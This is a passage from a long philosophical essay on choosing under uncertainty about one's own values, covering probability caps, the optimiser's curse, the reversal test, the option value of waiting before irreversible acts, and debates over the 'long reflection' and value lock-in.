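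This is a serious objection to an agent that judges each decision alone. Armstrong's design avoids it, as the two 0.75% coupons show, because the agent chooses a whole policy and combines the risk from every repetition. It would calculate a 63% chance of a crash and would not drive that way. By the same reasoning, it would refuse to give the mugger its wallet. If Pascal's estimate of one in 10 quadrillion is right and ε is 1%, a policy of paying every mugger becomes worth considering only if the agent expects to meet about 100 trillion of them.

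But the answer depends on whether we consider the policy of one car or of the whole fleet. Suppose a car will overtake dangerously only 100 times in its life, with a one-in-10-million risk of a crash each time. Its total risk is one in 100,000, which is still below the limit, so the car ignores the possibility of a crash. But a million cars with the same policy will have ten crashes on average. The manufacturer therefore has to apply the limit to the whole fleet.

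Adding everything together causes a different problem. Suppose each coupon has a 0.75% chance of saving a life, and the agent counts lives saved anywhere. The agent refuses a single coupon. But if someone on a distant planet has a separate 0.75% chance of being rescued by luck, buying the coupon raises the chance of at least one rescue to about 1.5%, so the agent buys it. Armstrong proves that learning a fact that doesn't affect utility gives the agent no reason to change its rule. Distant lives do affect the agent's utility, so it can make the same odd choices as Ben, who had to consider a distant galaxy because of his ceiling.

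The cap also has no effect on extreme outcomes that are likely. If a policy has a 60% chance of producing a vast population that does nothing but lie blissfully in warm baths, the Anti-Pascaline agent would give that world full value. Someone who maximises total happiness may doubt that they want such a world, and they would need a different rule to account for doubts about strange worlds.

### A penalty for strange situations

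Armstrong proposed one such rule in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. It automatically penalizes situations in which the features that normally accompany a strongly held value no longer occur together, as with willing slaves. Under this rule, people should at first treat such situations as bad and worth avoiding. He would therefore prefer robots without consciousness to willing slaves, and vat-grown meat to an animal that wants to be eaten.

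People's existing values aren't enough to limit the model here, because people object less to slavery when the slaves are willing, and a modest gain in total happiness might outweigh that objection. An added penalty partly makes up for the weaker objection.

Armstrong was trying to turn one person's values, at one moment, into a utility function. He adds a general dislike of strange situations, but admits that she might not share it, so adding it overrides her preferences to some extent. He thinks this caution is justified while people are still working out what their values are, and that they can be bolder later, when they act on those values.

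### Why the highest rating is usually too high

A commenter on the post thought the penalty was "more of a theorem than an axiom". The commenter argued that we should guess low when in doubt, because if we overestimate how good a situation is and are good at getting what we want, we'll bring it about and have to live with it, while underestimating one only means missing an opportunity. The first reply, apparently Armstrong's, was that this was an interesting idea to consider further. When someone asked again four years later whether he agreed, he wrote that he believed he did.

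The commenter's argument relies on a statistical effect called the optimiser's curse. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which explains a 2006 paper on the effect by James Smith and Robert Winkler, illustrated it with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels contain random errors of up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of these labels is 60. Anyone who trusts the labels will choose the box marked 60 and get five fewer coins than the first box holds.

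Nobody needs to be biased for this to happen. Suppose someone rates several options that are in fact equally good, and her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is as likely to be too low as too high, but the option with the highest rating probably got there through a large error in its favour. With three options, the highest rating is about 0.85 too high on average, and with 30 options about 2 too high. Chen and Tyler (1999) give an approximation for any number of options, *n*:

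average excess of the highest rating ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n))

Here Φ⁻¹ takes a share of the bell curve and gives the point, in standard deviations above the mean, that this share lies below. For 1,000 options, the excess is about 3.2.

The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others, but it doesn't disappear quickly. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures because a simulation error had made the effect look too small. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, a person picks the best one 73% of the time, but the value of her pick still falls short of her estimate by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported.

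Now suppose all 1,000 options are still equally good, but ten are strange, and her errors about those ten are five times as large. The best-rated ordinary option will have a rating about 3.2 too high, and the best-rated strange one about 7.7 too high. One of the ten strange options will come top about 95% of the time. This does no harm if they are as good as the rest, but if every strange option is worse by 3 units, one of them will still come top about two times in three.

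A person might search through possible futures for the one that her simple model of her values ranks highest. She knows roughly what ordinary futures would be like, so she rates them fairly accurately. Her ratings of strange futures are much less accurate, so one of them is likely to rank highest by mistake.

### Discounting high ratings or penalising strangeness

The standard remedy is to combine each rating with what one would have expected beforehand, and to trust the rating less if its likely error is larger. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the options' true values and *e* that of the rating errors. If both follow bell curves, the corrected rating is

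average + (rating − average) × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose *s* is 1. For an ordinary option with an error of 1, the last factor is 1/2, so a rating 3 above average becomes 1.5 above. For a strange option with an error of 5, the factor is 1/26, so a rating 8 above average becomes only 0.3 above. The ordinary option now ranks higher. This is why the commenter who called the penalty a theorem added that someone who tracks her uncertainty this way no longer needs the penalty as a separate axiom.

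Unlike Armstrong's penalty, this correction also raises low ratings, so a strange option rated 8 below average moves up to 0.3 below. Random error gives us a reason to distrust high ratings of strange situations, but no reason to think that strange situations are worse on average. A separate reason to think so is that people have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves, and most large random changes to a well-arranged thing make it worse. But that reason is less convincing for people whom the present arrangements don't suit.

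A fixed penalty also works less well the longer she searches. To give an ordinary option an even chance of winning, she would have to subtract about 4.3 from each strange option's rating if ten of the 1,000 options were strange, and about 9 if 100 were. The correction avoids this problem because it discounts each rating by the same fraction however many options she compares.

Both methods deal poorly with a mistake that affects many ratings at once. For example, a model that counts only happiness overrates every world of contented idleness because it gives no weight to what people do with their lives. Neither the figure of 3.2 nor the correction allows for such shared errors, because both assume that the error in each rating is independent.

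It is also unclear what "error" means here. An estimate of the number of coins in a box can be wrong because that number doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But if a woman has no view yet about willing slaves, there is no true view for her rating to differ from. We could define the error as the difference between her present rating and the verdict she would reach after living in a world with willing slaves, or after long reflection, but she might reach more than one verdict.

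### The reversal test

The obvious objection to the penalty is that it favours the world as it is. Armstrong admits this and calls it a level of status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, treat status quo bias as a mistake, an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a very reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose to keep what they had, and under 6% of each group chose the other's service.

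Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Many people expect the overall results to be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to make everyone less intelligent. Most would say no, so they must believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since very few points on a long scale can be such peaks. Under this reversal test, people who reject a change in either direction have to explain why the present position is so good. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

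There is sometimes a good reason to leave things alone. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and we would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings. Risk can also be a reason, but only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, so they would have ruled out our future if they had penalised every future they could not understand.

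A second version, the double reversal test, accounts for the drawbacks of change. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take the treatment to make up for it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. People who would let intelligence rise in this case have a strong reason to think the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

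One reader of Armstrong's post tried a similar reversal on his example. The reader imagined a world of people who are happier than we are because their desires fit together perfectly, but who can't conceive of liberty or prestige, and asked whether it would be good to make them like us if it would be bad for us to become like them. The reader had expected the reversal to count against the penalty, but came to agree that the cases were ambiguous and that some bias towards the status quo was justified.

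Armstrong answered that we can decline to change such people and still prefer that nobody create them. He was trying to describe the values that someone actually has, so he thought those values should have a special place. Someone with different values would get a different result, and from our point of view that would be a loss. When the reader asked whether this would permit only changes that make nobody worse off, Armstrong said it would not, because the rule fixes a starting point for a person's values and she can then accept losses in one thing for gains in another.

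He also stressed that the penalty applies "initially at least" and that other preferences can override it. For example, someone who already wants to respect the results of her own reflection can drop the penalty if she reflects and finds the new situation acceptable. The penalty remains only where she has no other relevant preference.

The reversal test is weaker against this penalty than against the objection to intelligence. It works best on something we can raise or lower by small amounts, and no scale puts willing slavery a small step from our world. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because it is less surprising if a wide range contains a peak. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that people can meet its challenge in a way the two overlooked.

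Still, the reader's example shows that the penalty isn't evidence about which world is better. If the contented people adopted Armstrong's rule, they would penalise our world as we penalise theirs. Both groups could be acting sensibly, because each would be cautious about a world unfamiliar to it.

### What a person must know to use the rules

To use the cap, a person needs a utility function they trust for everything their policy is reasonably likely to bring about. They also need to know how likely each result is and which offers they will meet for the rest of their life. Small mistakes can matter a great deal near the limit. If ε is 1%, a great success adds nothing to a policy's value when its chance is 0.9%, but counts in full when its chance is 1.1%. Armstrong accepts that no realistic agent could examine every policy in enough detail. A person might manage a rough version by deciding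 in advance about whole classes of risk, such as dangerous overtaking, instead of one risk at a time.

The penalty requires less arithmetic, but whoever applies it has to recognise when a concept's usual features no longer occur together. Suppose an employer offers its staff a harmless drug that makes dull work delightful. One employee may think this is no stranger than good coffee, while another may see it as the first step towards willing slavery. The penalty applies only if the second employee is right, and Armstrong gives no test for deciding that.

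She also has to decide how large the penalty should be. If her simple model gives every happy life the same value, the happiness in a world of 10^20 contented slaves will outweigh any penalty she would think of applying to a world of a thousand. She could make the penalty grow with the population, or limit how much happiness can count in a world's favour, though a limit would have the same drawbacks here as elsewhere. To choose, she needs some idea of whether any amount of happiness could make up for a world of willing slaves, which is one of the questions her values were tentative about to begin with.

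## Acting now or waiting when an action cannot be undone

To use Armstrong's cap or his penalty, a person has to put numbers on matters she is unsure about. His critic drew a simpler lesson from their exchange, that people shouldn't take extreme and irreversible action on a simple model of their values that looks appealing at the moment. The critic mentioned this in passing and didn't argue for it, but it seems to need five premises:

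1. A simple model of a person's values may be wrong, especially about extreme cases.
2. An extreme action would put her, or other people, in such a case.
3. If the action is irreversible, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.
4. If she waits, she can find out whether the model is right.
5. Waiting costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

The advice to wait applies only to actions that are both extreme and irreversible. Eating a sandwich is irreversible, but nobody needs to settle her values before doing it. The advice assumes that a simple model may be wrong about extreme cases, which is easy to accept because rules that agree about everyday rescues can disagree about a trillion lives. It also assumes that a person will learn something by waiting and won't lose too much, and these two assumptions are doubtful.

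### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam, but doesn't know how much later generations will value the valley. If it builds now, it can't restore the valley, but if it waits, it can still build. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that this asymmetry is a reason to wait even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the value of what a decision-maker may learn by waiting quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn more.

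The government in this example is unsure what other people will want, but a person can also be unsure what she herself will want, which is closer to Armstrong's subject. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options from which a person will pick one later. A diner booking a table for next week may prefer a restaurant that serves both steak and salad to any restaurant that serves only one of them. If she knew she would want steak, the salad would add nothing. Kreps proved that people whose preferences have this pattern choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The theorem holds whether their tastes will change or they will discover tastes they already have, so people can value flexibility without settling that dispute.

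Suppose Mira must decide whether to join the mind-readers, and nobody who joins can leave. Her simple model of her values includes only loneliness and deceit, so joining is the better choice under that model. She thinks the model has a 70% chance of being right. Joining is worth +100 to her if the model is right and −150 if it is wrong. Staying at home is worth 0.

Joining now: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

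Now suppose that if she waited, she would learn for certain whether the model is right, but would lose a tenth of the benefit. She would then join only if the model was right.

Waiting: 0.7 × 90 = 63

Waiting is better even though joining now has a positive expected value. If delay destroys a fraction *d* of the benefit, waiting is worth 70 × (1 − *d*), which is less than the 25 expected from joining now only when *d* is more than about 64%.

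*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how two measures of this advantage differ. If Mira waited but learned nothing, she would join later anyway, for an expected value of 63 − 45 = 18. Learning the answer raises this to 63, and the increase of 45 is the quasi-option value. The other measure, which comes from the study of investments, is the net gain from waiting and learning instead of joining now. It is lower, at 38, because it subtracts what she loses by delaying.

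Certainty is a lot to hope for. If the evidence is right only some of the time, whichever way the truth lies, waiting is worth less:

| How often the evidence is right | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63 | Wait |
| 90% | 52 | Wait |
| 80% | 41 | Wait |
| 65% | 25 | About equal |
| 50% | 18 | Join now |

In the last row, the evidence is no better than a coin toss, so Mira would ignore it and join late, losing a tenth of the benefit and gaining nothing by waiting.

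The figure of −150 matters just as much. If joining by mistake were worth −20 instead, joining now would be worth 64 and waiting 63, even if waiting gave her perfect evidence. But −150 is supposed to measure how bad joining would be by the values she has if her model is wrong, and she doesn't know what those values are. She can still use the calculation to see how bad a mistake would have to be before waiting made sense.

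### Learning about a world without staying in it

The calculation assumes that Mira can learn about life among the mind-readers without joining for good. If she can learn about it only by joining for good, she learns nothing by waiting and ends up a little worse off.

A commenter under Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* compared two people who were sure of what they wanted. One is a student who wants to be a doctor because her parents would be proud of her. She trains for more than ten years and realises within a month of starting work that she hates it, but she can still resign. The other is sure that he values happiness, and sends out machines that turn the whole universe, including his own body, into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, so he can't undo his choice or even regret it.

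If the mind-readers accept visitors, Mira could ask to live with them for a month as a trial and then go home. But a visitor who can go home doesn't find out what it is like to be unable to leave, and a month is too short to learn whether she would get used to the noise of other minds or slowly lose something she valued. The month might also change her, so that she no longer judges by the values she wanted to test. And she would learn little about a society of 10^20 from a trial with a hundred people.

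Mira could also ask people who already live among the mind-readers. Their approval is evidence only if they are more likely to approve when her model is right than when it is wrong. If living there makes 95% of people approve of it, whatever they valued before, then hearing that a resident approves should leave her confidence unchanged at 70%. She would learn more from someone who had joined and managed to leave, especially if that person had once cared about privacy as much as she does.

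The commenter suggested inching forward, seeing what happens and deliberating before the next step. This works for a society that can introduce mind-reading in one town, for one hour a day, and stop if people dislike it. But once people have taken a step, they may no longer want to reverse it. Steps can also add up, as they did for the dying person who traded with the devil. A sensible person would therefore decide before she starts what would make her turn back, and tell someone who isn't taking the steps with her.

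The commenter used a story about arithmetic to distinguish learning from mere influence. Someone spends a century looking for the prime factors of an enormous number and finds only two. A stranger suggests another, and she confirms it by division. He then hypnotises her into believing that the number is 2 × 2. He has changed her mind both times, but she could check only the first answer for herself. As another participant objected, values may have no such independent answer, but Mira can still prefer reasons that would persuade people the mind-readers have never met.

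Waiting for experience doesn't help with the googolplex ticket, because living through the result can't show whether the chance was worth $100. A better argument might help, but finding one doesn't require waiting for the world to change.

### When delay is the mistake

The example also assumed that the offer stays open. Suppose instead that Mira has a 1% chance each year of losing it for good, and that delay has no other cost. After about 100 years, the chance that the offer is still open falls below 36%, and waiting that long would be worth less to her than joining at the start, even if she had perfect knowledge by then. If the annual risk is 0.1%, she reaches that point after about 1,000 years, and if it is 0.01%, after about 10,000. So delay can be irreversible too, and someone who waits may be making an extreme choice without noticing it.

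*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives humanity might lose by delaying space settlement. It supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and that an average star could support 10^10 people, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated people, the estimate rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

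Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, even though these figures seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use its resources for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would waste 1% of them. An action that raised the chance of ever using them by one percentage point would therefore be worth at least that long a delay. By the same reasoning, spending 10,000 years deciding what to value would waste only one part in 100,000, as long as the waiting didn't increase the risk of disaster.

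People who care mainly about those already alive get a different answer. Nobody alive today will benefit from a better world that arrives in 10,000 years, so by this view a delay that long loses the whole benefit, well over the 64% limit in Mira's case. Bostrom accepted that people with this view must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age first.

The loss from delay therefore depends partly on the values a person is waiting to settle. Anna counts every life equally, so she should regard each second of delay as a loss of ten trillion lives. Ben's concern levels off at a billion, and a few seconds' worth of those lives would already bring him so close to his maximum concern that he couldn't notice the difference. A person torn between Anna's values and Ben's can't calculate the loss from waiting without giving some weight to each.

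Some choices can't wait. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2018) points out that people already act on small chances of disaster when they fasten a seatbelt, vote or build a safer nuclear reactor. He thinks it is hard to undermine the case for mainstream projects to protect the far future without also undermining the case for these ordinary precautions. He also thinks it would be naive to put such projects ahead of everything else if their chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion. The critic's advice to wait before taking extreme or irreversible actions doesn't rule out wearing a seatbelt, which is neither and keeps more options open than it closes. But the advice is less helpful when the precaution is also drastic, such as a permanent world police force to prevent nuclear war.

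Armstrong has argued that leaving values undecided can be deadly. Many puzzles about strange cases are harmless, but some involve both a huge possible good and a huge possible harm. One of his examples is a technology that copies people's brains into computers imperfectly. It would end death as we know it and perhaps most suffering, but it might subtly change people's personalities, or replace a year of someone's memories with pictures and videos stored outside her mind. A society that hasn't decided how much of a person must survive could refuse the technology and let billions die, or accept it and replace everyone with different people.

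Armstrong also asked whether we would accept a slightly higher risk of human extinction to avoid worlds such as those with willing slaves. A reader pointed out that such worlds seem more dangerous than their absence. Armstrong answered that the means of preventing them, such as heavy-handed intervention by an artificial intelligence, might be even more dangerous. Having no settled view doesn't protect anyone, because events or people with firmer opinions will then decide the matter.

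### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal is that humanity as a whole should wait. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gives the Oxford Global Priorities Institute's definition of the long reflection as a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating such questions for 10,000 years before anyone travelled to the stars. He was worried by confident mistakes in the past. For example, Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, but he thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well.

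In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the long reflection the second of three stages. Humanity would first bring the risk of extinction, or of any other permanent loss of its potential, down to a low and lasting level. It would then reflect on what is good, and finally pursue what it had decided. The order matters because the risk of such a catastrophe this century is, by Ord's estimate, one in six. If the risk stayed the same in each later century, the chance of surviving would fall below 36% after about 565 years. With Mira's numbers, reflecting for longer than that would be worse than acting at once, whatever people learned from it.

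Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks people would have to make many of the irreversible decisions they meant to postpone until the long reflection just to reach it. They might need a world government, or a single power that controlled all the nuclear weapons, to remove the threat of nuclear war. They might also need to alter their own brains before they could reason well enough.

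He also doubts that it would last. Anyone who broke the truce and reached the galaxy first might gain enormously. If people expect someone to break it, they have less reason to keep waiting, which makes a break more likely. Preventing this might take an authoritarian government. And 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for descendants more remote from them than they are from the builders of the pyramids. The wiki article *Long reflection* uses such objections to argue that safety and keeping options open trade off against each other throughout history, so it may make no sense to separate them into two stages.

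In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objects that irreversible change is common. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far stricter global control than preventing nuclear war would. Meanwhile, people would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

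Ord replied in the comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction* that Hanson was attacking a straw man. He and MacAskill want to delay only radical choices, such as building superintelligent machines or spreading across the galaxy, and would let people adopt those that prove safe along the way. Ord would ideally allow thousands of years for this process, and he has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable share of its future. Delaying only radical choices answers Hanson's worry about a frozen society. But if ordinary change continues for thousands of years, people's values will change too, and those who finally make the radical choices will judge them by values that nobody deliberately chose.

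A different objection is that people might think worse in such a period. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* is a deliberate attempt to imagine how the plan could go wrong. War, trade and scarcity harm groups that misunderstand the world. Without these pressures, the ideas that spread might be those that are most fun to believe or most useful for shaming doubters. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests varied social experiments and fairly free migration, so that people can show which societies they prefer by moving to them. The critic replies that a society could attract migrants by living off its neighbours. For example, a society that raised no children might be pleasant to live in but would depend on other societies' children.

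The same critic admits that MacAskill doesn't clearly forbid economic growth, though the harshest version of the objection assumes that he does. War and trade also don't obviously select for moral truth, since slave-owning empires prospered through both for thousands of years.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) thinks the main problem is people's flaws rather than a shortage of time. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, are easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible arguments, and care about status much more than they admit. He therefore proposes a long process of repairing these flaws, though it may fail. He bases his hope on the slow and rather mysterious moral progress people have already made.

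Ord saw this as part of the same project, but he and Dai disagree about the order. Ord would deal with the present dangers before turning to long reflection. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected its own flaws, because flawed people might lock in a bad result or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. If Dai is right, humanity has no safe period in which to wait, and people have to improve their judgement while still relying on it to avoid disaster.

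### How much depends on the exact values

Waiting would matter less if many different sets of values led to nearly equally good futures. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that this is probably not the case. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach. They describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental destruction, and ask whether even this would be mostly great.

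One theory of well-being counts only pleasant experience, another counts getting what you want, and a third adds goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today, people who hold any of these theories can support much the same things, such as health, education and money. But an advanced civilisation could create beings that feel constant bliss and know nothing. If only experience matters, a world of scholars and friends would waste resources that could have supported such beings, but if knowledge and friendship matter too, a world of blissful beings would lose nearly everything of value.

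Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger with a model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value of a future is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three in four futures have a value below 0.035, and only one in a thousand has a value above about 0.48. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.82 across the factors, but its value is only 0.1.

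*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model in *Better Futures*, which multiplies factors to get a future's value, leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because the product of two negative factors is positive, so a world that is terrible in two ways would count as good. It is also unclear why the factors should be multiplied. If they are added instead, a world with one serious flaw can still be very good, and people have less reason to put off choosing until they get everything right.

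Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on value need not make a great future easier to reach if it applies to the whole universe. The universe may contain countless other civilisations, in which case humanity can change the total by only a tiny fraction, and most curves are nearly straight over so short a stretch. Someone with such a ceiling would then compare human futures much as Anna does. Ben's formula is an exception, because the value he sees in adding lives here levels off after a few billion, however many lives exist elsewhere.

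If the exact values matter this much, fixing them early would be dangerous. *Here Are The Pathways* defines lock-in as some feature of the world becoming stable for centuries or longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, these causes include institutions that advanced AI enforces, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He says he isn't very confident that these things will happen, and the one-third figure is his own judgement.

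Moorhouse and MacAskill think caution can be risky too. A society might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and never learn what further reflection would have taught it. It might let its values drift until they became worthless. Or it might become so afraid of moral error that it stifled the openness it needed to find its mistakes. Leaving other star systems untouched would be the best outcome on some environmental views and a loss of nearly everything on others.

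Their way of measuring value also has a consequence that should worry anyone who takes the critic's advice seriously. If a wonderful but modest future is worth less than half as much as the best one, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to having the modest one for certain. Anyone who took that gamble would be relying on a simple model of value to risk an outcome that can't be undone. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this implication as a reason their view isn't obvious. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse adds that it would be wrong to think of futures with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren, because even our own world without its suffering might be one of them.

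MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he concedes that the strongest argument against his approach is that nobody knows how easy it is to improve the long-term future in this way.

The commenter who told the story of the doctor suggested, more modestly, that for now people could avoid pushing any set of values to its limit and begin with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty and reversing climate change. The commenter also considered a safeguard to keep later generations from straying too far from the values people held in 2026, but noted that earlier civilisations that had tried the same thing would probably have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands.
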